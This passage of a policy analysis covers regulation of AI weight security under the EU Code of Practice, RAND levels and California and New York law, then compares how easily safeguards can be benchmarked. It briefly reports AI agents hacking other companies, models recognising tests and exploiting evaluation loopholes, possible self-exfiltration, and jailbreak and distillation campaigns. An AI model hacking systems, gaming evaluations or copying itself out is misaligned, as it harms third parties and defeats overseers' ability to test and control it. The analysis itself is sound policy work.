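The final Code is therefore looser than the third draft about the goal but firmer about individual measures. The third draft had also cited controls from the NIST catalogue that an assessor could have checked directly, including PM-12 (an insider threat programme) and CA-8(2) (red team exercises). The final chapter still covers insider threats and red teaming but drops the references. It also drops the storage of weights on dedicated devices, a measure that RAND places at SL3.

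The final chapter does not explain why SL3 was removed, and the chairs' explanation from March covers only the earlier change. But developers would have found the old wording hard to sign, since by Thiergart's estimate most had not yet reached SL3. The SL4 clause would have been even harder to accept, because a company with one of the world's best models could hardly deny that it foresaw an OC4 operation, and would therefore have had to promise protection that might take years to build.

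The phrase "other expected threat actors" only partly removes this difficulty. A signatory that expects a foreign intelligence service to attack must include that service in its security goal and adopt measures that meet the goal. The final text gives signatories more freedom to decide which attackers they expect, and the public may never see what they decide.

### The exemption for weaker models

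Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly available weights. Google's exception for comparable open models follows the same reasoning. It is hard to decide what counts as inferior.

Suppose a company has a closed model that trails the best open one on most tests. The scores below are invented.

| Test | Closed model | Best open model |
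|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60 | 70 |
| Hacking | 55 | 65 |
| AI research | 50 | 45 |
| Average | 55 | 60 |

If "inferior" refers to average capability, the closed model is exempt, and Commitment 6 doesn't require its owner to set a Security Goal, keep a register of copies or use encryption. If it means inferior in every dangerous capability, the owner must protect the model, because a thief would gain a model that is better at AI research than any available for download. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct, but the stricter one seems better because, under its recitals, the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

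The wording is also slightly too strict. If one open model were better than a closed model at biology and hacking, and another were better at AI research, a thief could download both and would gain little by stealing the closed one. The stricter reading would still give the closed model no exemption, because neither open model alone would be better at everything.

A closed model that scores below an open model on every test can still need protection, because an attacker might want to tamper with it instead of copying it. The better open model doesn't protect the closed model's users from that. The exemption covers all of Commitment 6, including the check of training data for tampering. An exempt developer would still have its duty under Article 55, which has no such exemption, but would have to work out for itself what that duty requires.

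A model can also gain or lose the exemption during its life. A half-trained model may be worse than the best open model in March but better by May. The developer can't build a secure cluster in two months, so in practice it has to plan for the full duty from the start of training. After release, if open models keep catching up as quickly as they do now, a closed model could become exempt within about a year, while millions of people still use it.

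A developer that relies on the exemption should have to show its comparison. The Code of Practice requires this for other shortcuts. A signatory that wants lighter treatment because its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one must run up-to-date tests, allow a safety margin and justify the result in its Model Report. Commitment 6 sets out no equivalent procedure for the exemption.

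### Who signed, and what enforcement has changed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one that covers protecting weights. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. If Meta's models pose systemic risk, Article 55 still applies to them, and Meta has to show compliance another way.

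The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office held technical discussions with providers. The Commission describes these discussions as its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

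The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, although lawyers disputed how far the Act reached (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

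In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It was still assessing their replies in early December, and formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

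These inquiries concern models that broke into other companies' systems, not stolen weights. They could still extend to weight security, because the Code counts a model that exfiltrates itself as an insider threat and requires isolated environments to reduce that risk. No published decision yet shows what the AI Office would consider an inadequate Security Goal, or how good a substitute measure has to be. Until one does, signatories can rely mainly on the Code's text and their private discussions with the AI Office.

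The AI Office may also struggle to check what it receives. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. One of the groups, Pour Demain, had separately found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

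The objection applies well to weight security. An official can learn from a Model Report that the developer keeps a register of copies, but finding an unlisted copy requires access to the developer's network and people who know where to look. The AI Office's power to obtain access to a model for evaluation doesn't obviously help, because a model's answers reveal very little about who can copy its weights.

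### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

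The act doesn't say which standards count or how strong the protection must be. ISO/IEC 27001 clearly qualifies as an international standard, and NIST SP 800-53 as a national one. It is less clear whether RAND's levels qualify, since RAND is neither a standards body nor an industry group. A developer could probably satisfy the clause by describing its ISO certificate and SOC 2 reports, even if neither covers the cluster where it is training its newest model.

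SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's own framework enforceable. A company that fails to follow its framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised SL3 in its framework and fell short, California's attorney general could seek that penalty. This makes a public promise more credible, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording, such as "industry-leading security", to "SL3". The law sets no minimum security level that would offset this incentive.

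California's SB 53 has a weak rule on reporting thefts of model weights. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, that provision would not require a report, whereas the EU Code would require one within five days of the developer finding out.

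New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm from unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". It also made the theft of weights reportable if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's approach. The amended act keeps a shorter reporting deadline than California's law.

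| | EU Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on weights | Set a Security Goal and take measures that meet it | Publish and follow a description of security practices | Largely as in California |
| Minimum attacker | A well-funded criminal team, and insiders | None | None |
| Named standards | None required; RAND given as an example | None | None |
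| Usual deadline for incident reports | Five days for stolen weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

No federal condition on weight security is public. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so its terms could include a condition on weight security that outsiders haven't seen. If government testers ever receive a model's weights, their copy will also need protection.

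### Should the law name a level?

The main argument for naming a specific security level is that it makes developers easier to compare. If every developer had to meet SL3, a regulator could assess them all against the same standard, and no company could gain an advantage by defending only against weaker attackers. Developers that worry about falling behind less careful rivals should welcome a shared minimum, because it removes part of the collective action problem that Anthropic and Google describe.

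RAND's text is poorly suited to being a legal standard because it doesn't define a clear test for meeting each level. A company accused of missing SL3 could argue for years about what "can likely thwart" means. The law would also depend on a document that a private American organisation can revise at any time. If the law instead specified the 2024 version, the measures in it would become outdated as AI made attacks cheaper.

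A single required level would also be wrong for some models. SL3 may be about right for a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon, but too low for one that can automate AI research. A developer that had met the legal minimum might also find it harder to persuade its board to pay for more security. A goal that developers set themselves can rise with their models' capabilities, and Measure 6.1 requires signatories to take current and expected capabilities into account.

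The EU's final text is a better compromise than the removal of "SL3" suggests. It keeps RAND's fairly clear description of the attacker but leaves out its lists of security measures, which RAND thought each developer should adapt. The AI Office can still compare signatories, because all of them must protect against at least the same set of attackers and explain how their measures relate to recognised guidance.

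Unlike RAND's wording, the text does not say how likely the protection must be to work. A company that aims to stop nine syndicates in ten and one that aims to stop six in ten could write the same Security Goal. RAND's "likely" was vague, but it ruled out a system that would probably fail.

Customers, investors and rival developers can't make the comparison that the AI Office can. The Code requires only summaries for the public, with sensitive details removed, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Keeping network layouts and alarm settings secret makes sense, but secrecy is harder to justify for the Security Goal, because knowing that a developer aims to stop crime syndicates and its own senior engineers gives an attacker almost no help. Publishing the goals in a common form, with the expected chance of success and the date the measures will be working, would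 provide much of the comparability of a named level without writing RAND's lists into law.

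## Is weight protection easier to benchmark than other safeguards?

One could argue that weight protection is the easiest AI safeguard to benchmark, and that a regulator with a small staff should begin there. The EU Code could describe a well-funded criminal team in a few words because information security already had a vocabulary for attackers. Security specialists have also had decades to write standards, train auditors and investigate breaches. The British standard from which ISO/IEC 27001 descends dates from 1995, long before anyone needed to test whether a chatbot could help with biological weapons.

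Gekker and colleagues come close to this view when they advise the field to build on existing security frameworks. But they do not compare weight protection with other safeguards, and they stress how much of AI security is new. Whether the argument works depends on what "easy to benchmark" means.

### Five tests

A safeguard is easy to benchmark to the extent that:

1. people agree which attacker it should stop, or which outcome it should prevent;
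2. they agree on a list of measures;
3. independent assessors exist and share a method;
4. a test result predicts how the safeguard will perform in reality;
5. there is a record of failures against which to check those predictions.

Crash ratings for cars do well on all five criteria. Laboratories run the same crashes with the same dummies, and accident records let researchers check whether people in highly rated cars are hurt less often. Without those records, the ratings could be precise and consistent but still wrong. Prediction and a record of failures therefore matter more than the other three criteria, and AI safeguards are weakest on these two.

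The table compares weight protection with three other safeguards. Defences against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Capability evaluations measure what a model could help someone do, and developers use the results to decide which protections the model needs. Assurance against misalignment is evidence that a model does not pursue goals its developer did not intend, or could not do serious harm if it did.

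| Test | Weight protection | Defences against misuse | Capability evaluations | Assurance against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed attacker or outcome | Good: RAND's classes, and a legal minimum in the EU Code | Partial: some answers are clearly forbidden, but much research has both good and bad uses | Partial: thresholds exist, often in vague terms | Poor: companies describe good behaviour without a pass mark |
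| Agreed measures | Good up to SL3; experts dispute SL4 and SL5 | Partial: similar tools, seldom tied to a threshold | Partial: similar subjects, different methods | Poor: mostly plans for research |
| Independent assessors with a method | Partial: many security firms, no agreed procedure for AI companies | Partial: skilled testers, few firm commitments to use them | Partial: government institutes run tests, but outsiders have little say in developers' own | Poor: a few research groups with young methods |
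| Test that predicts performance | Poor: each attack takes months, and no commercial team can imitate a top state | Fairly good: testers can attack the real product thousands of times | Partial, and getting worse: some models recognise tests | Poor: a misaligned model may have reason to behave well in tests |
| Record of failures | Poor: no confirmed theft of closed weights | Fairly good, for misuse that providers detect | Poor: it is hard to tell how much a model contributed to harm | Partial: documented incidents in 2026 |

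### Where security is ahead

Weight protection is most clearly ahead of other safeguards in how precisely companies can state their goals. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks, only two companies got any credit for a measurable security threshold. One was Google, which got it by citing RAND's levels. No company scored above 10 percent for a measurable threshold on misuse defences, such as a requirement that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeed. For assurance against misalignment, eight of the 12 companies scored zero on thresholds of any kind, and the median score for the measures themselves was 6 percent.

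Outside checks are also more common for security than for other safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that when companies let third parties vet how they monitor their safeguards, it was mostly for security. OpenAI committed to regular outside audits of its security controls, but not of its safeguards against misuse or misalignment.

However, companies do not necessarily use mature standards. Scores for security measures ranged from zero for xAI and Naver to 74 percent for Amazon, the widest spread for any group of protective measures in the study. Although both companies had access to the same decades of published guidance, Amazon named specific encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had implemented appropriate information security standards.

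The availability of trained auditors is also a limited advantage. Gekker and colleagues say that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards, and that the field has not agreed on what to test. They call for studies of whether different assessors would reach the same result and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. No one yet knows whether a developer with a good score for weight protection is less likely to have its weights stolen, even by criminals. Evidence from other industries supports only a modest benefit from certification against ordinary attacks.

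### Defences that testers can attack thousands of times

Misuse defences have newer standards than weight protection but are much easier to test. A tester can send a prompt, record whether the model gave the forbidden help, and try again a second later. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the tester can rule out a success rate above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At ten cents an attempt, this would cost $300. Ruling out a success rate above 20 percent for theft by a crime syndicate, with the same confidence, would take 14 failed operations and cost up to $14 million.

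The share of attacks that a safeguard stops is easy to measure but can mislead, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

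If 12 of the 12,000 had worked, the defences would have had a success rate of 99.9 percent but still left 12 reliable ways around them. A better score would be the time, skill and money an attacker needs to find the first reliable technique. RAND measures attackers in similar units, so benchmarks for misuse could borrow from its scale.

Testers also measure whether a model gave a forbidden answer, which is not the same as whether it helped someone do harm. Anthropic reports two cases of toxin research that its biological filter largely failed to impede. The filter worked as designed: it is meant to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in such work, and that only vetted users should have access to the most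 advanced biological capabilities. A filter could therefore score perfectly on tests of the content it is designed to block and still let through work that worries the company.

### Evaluations and misalignment

Capability evaluations are easy to repeat too, but are becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

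Unreliable evaluations are also a problem for weight security, since developers use them to choose a security level. A developer could prove that it had reached SL3 and still leave its weights badly underprotected if its evaluations had missed a model capability that called for SL4.

Assurance against misalignment is the hardest safeguard to benchmark overall, but it has recently gained a documented real-world case. OpenAI described its models' actions in the Hugging Face incident as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and published a technical report on them. Researchers can use that record to check whether a proposed test or monitoring system would have caught the behaviour. No comparable record exists for the theft of closed weights. However, a handful of incidents is too few to calibrate a benchmark, and they provide little evidence about a model that hides its aims more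 successfully.

The maturity argument holds for describing weight protection and checking that it is in place, at least up to SL3, but not for measuring results. Methods for measuring results are more advanced for misuse defences, and nobody has a usable test of whether a developer's weights are safe from the most capable states.

### Imitation without theft

CNAS (2026), a US think tank, lists three ways to catch up with the leading developers: more computing power, industrial espionage and distillation. A developer with a perfect score for weight protection would block only part of the espionage.

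Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised uses of distillation from adversarial ones. When Chinese companies distilled American models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treated it as a breach of their terms of service, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026). The legal complaint is therefore about a contract, even though the accounts often involve fraud.

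Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) disclosed campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. The three companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, so that its own model could learn from the grades.

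By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Moonshot answered some of its own customers' requests with Claude instead of its Kimi model and collected the exchanges for training.

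If Claude's answers to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 600 gigabytes of text, which is larger than a compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model. All of it would have left Anthropic's systems as normal product traffic, so any limit on outgoing data that stopped it would also have shut down the product.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe distillation as the core of the six Chinese companies' development strategy. They state, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. On 30 September, OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

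The accusations come from the accused companies' competitors and those competitors' government, so they call for some caution. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service, so its number is probably reliable, but it is harder to establish from outside how much those exchanges improved a rival's model. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges contain little about either subject, and that the original model's safeguards do not transfer.

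The agencies recommend looking for unusual accounts and usage, subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, and sharing information between AI companies and cloud providers. These measures defend a product, and a developer could neglect all of them while keeping its weights safe in an isolated building. Gekker and colleagues similarly note that their proposed tamper-proof module for weights would not stop someone from training an imitation on its answers, which they call an open problem for many uses of AI.

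Weight protection is still valuable when distillation is possible, because stealing the weights gives a thief the whole model at once, while distillation copies only some of its abilities. Protection is most valuable for models the public cannot use. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not generally available. For a model a developer uses only internally, stealing the weights may be the only way to get its abilities without building an equivalent.

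### Stealing the method

A rival can also steal the knowledge needed to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that, about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power for the same result.

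Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which will soon be out of date. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but using it takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang would therefore gain little from the method except by selling it, while a large rival developer might prefer it to the weights.

RAND's 2026 scheme has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each insight level builds on the measures for weights at the same level.

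| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Most lone professionals | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted channels; proper exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Classify documents formally; divide research into compartments with access lists; ban personal devices from AI research |
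| ISL4 | Most state operations | Separate compartments by encryption; soundproof rooms; restrict foreign travel and remote work |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Use only staff with security clearance or equivalent vetting; let nobody work in two of the most sensitive compartments; provide living quarters on site |

The main principle for protecting research insights is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person knows only the part of the research they need. This is necessary because insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a developer cannot gather them on a few guarded servers. Participants in the study were most worried about human intelligence gathering, including from employees who say too much at a conference. They also rated several attacks, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting former employees, as feasible even for amateurs,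 because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Compartmentalizing information hinders a research company, whose staff often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent levels for weights, and think some measures may need government help. The experts disagreed about soundproofing, shielding and other physical protection. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the cost, while most from the intelligence world considered it essential for defending against states.

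The ISL scheme uses RAND's definitions of attackers, but its scores would be harder to interpret than scores for weights. An assessor can search a network for unregistered copies of a weight file, but has no similar way to find insights that researchers remember. Each company also decides which of its insights are sensitive, so two companies at ISL3 might be protecting very different things. RAND accepts that a developer might reasonably aim to protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at only the second. A reader who sees only the level for weights could easily assume that the company's insights are also safe from most state operations.

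### Users who already have access

A state can use a model without stealing it. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian state espionage, that used Claude to automate much of its work against Ukrainian and European governments, from phishing to sorting stolen data. In a separate case, criminals took a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases, the users reached the model through its normal interface.

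Stealing the weights would still have helped these attackers more, since Anthropic could close their accounts and learn from what they did. But a benchmark for weight protection would not have counted either case, however many victims there were.

### Favouring what is easy to measure

These gaps create a risk that companies and regulators will concentrate on weight protection because they can measure it. Even within weight security, Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may improve their scores instead of their defences if no one tests real outcomes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people are rewarded for it. A developer could, for example, use 256-bit encryption for every registered copy of its weights and make no effort to find the unregistered ones.

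The risk also applies to how a company divides its budget between safeguards. Suppose that over some period a model has an independent 10 percent chance of causing severe harm through each of theft, misuse of the product and misalignment. The chance of at least one is 27 percent. Perfect weight protection would reduce this only to 19 percent. If the company had funded that protection by cutting its work on misalignment, and the misalignment risk had doubled as a result, the total would be 28 percent, slightly higher than before.

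There is some evidence that companies give more attention to safeguards that are easier to measure. The companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues made their most specific promises about security, and accepted the most outside vetting in that area. But this could be because nobody yet knows what a specific promise about misalignment would look like. A company can't be blamed for failing to adopt a standard that doesn't exist, and requiring one too early might lead it to optimise for a bad test.

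The best reply to the worry is that a firm minimum in one area is worth having even if the others lag behind. There is a particularly good case for setting one early for weight protection, because other safeguards depend on it. Defences against misuse do nothing to restrain a stolen copy. Limits on outgoing data that protect the weights also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. A regulator that waited until it could measure every safeguard equally well would leave the weights exposed in the meantime, for no benefit.

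This reply is convincing as long as the minimum does not crowd out other work, but it might directly hinder research into whether a model is safe. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need close access to its weights, and outside experts looking for signs of misalignment may need it too. RAND's limits on how many people can have such access make theft harder, but a developer could also improve its security score by excluding the people best able to find out whether the model is safe to use.

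Regulators can reduce this risk by publishing a separate result for each safeguard instead of one combined grade, so that good security cannot make up for missing evidence on misalignment. They can also make access for approved outside researchers part of the security requirement. A secure room where those researchers can work on the weights costs more than excluding them, but the developer then has no reason to choose between the two safeguards.
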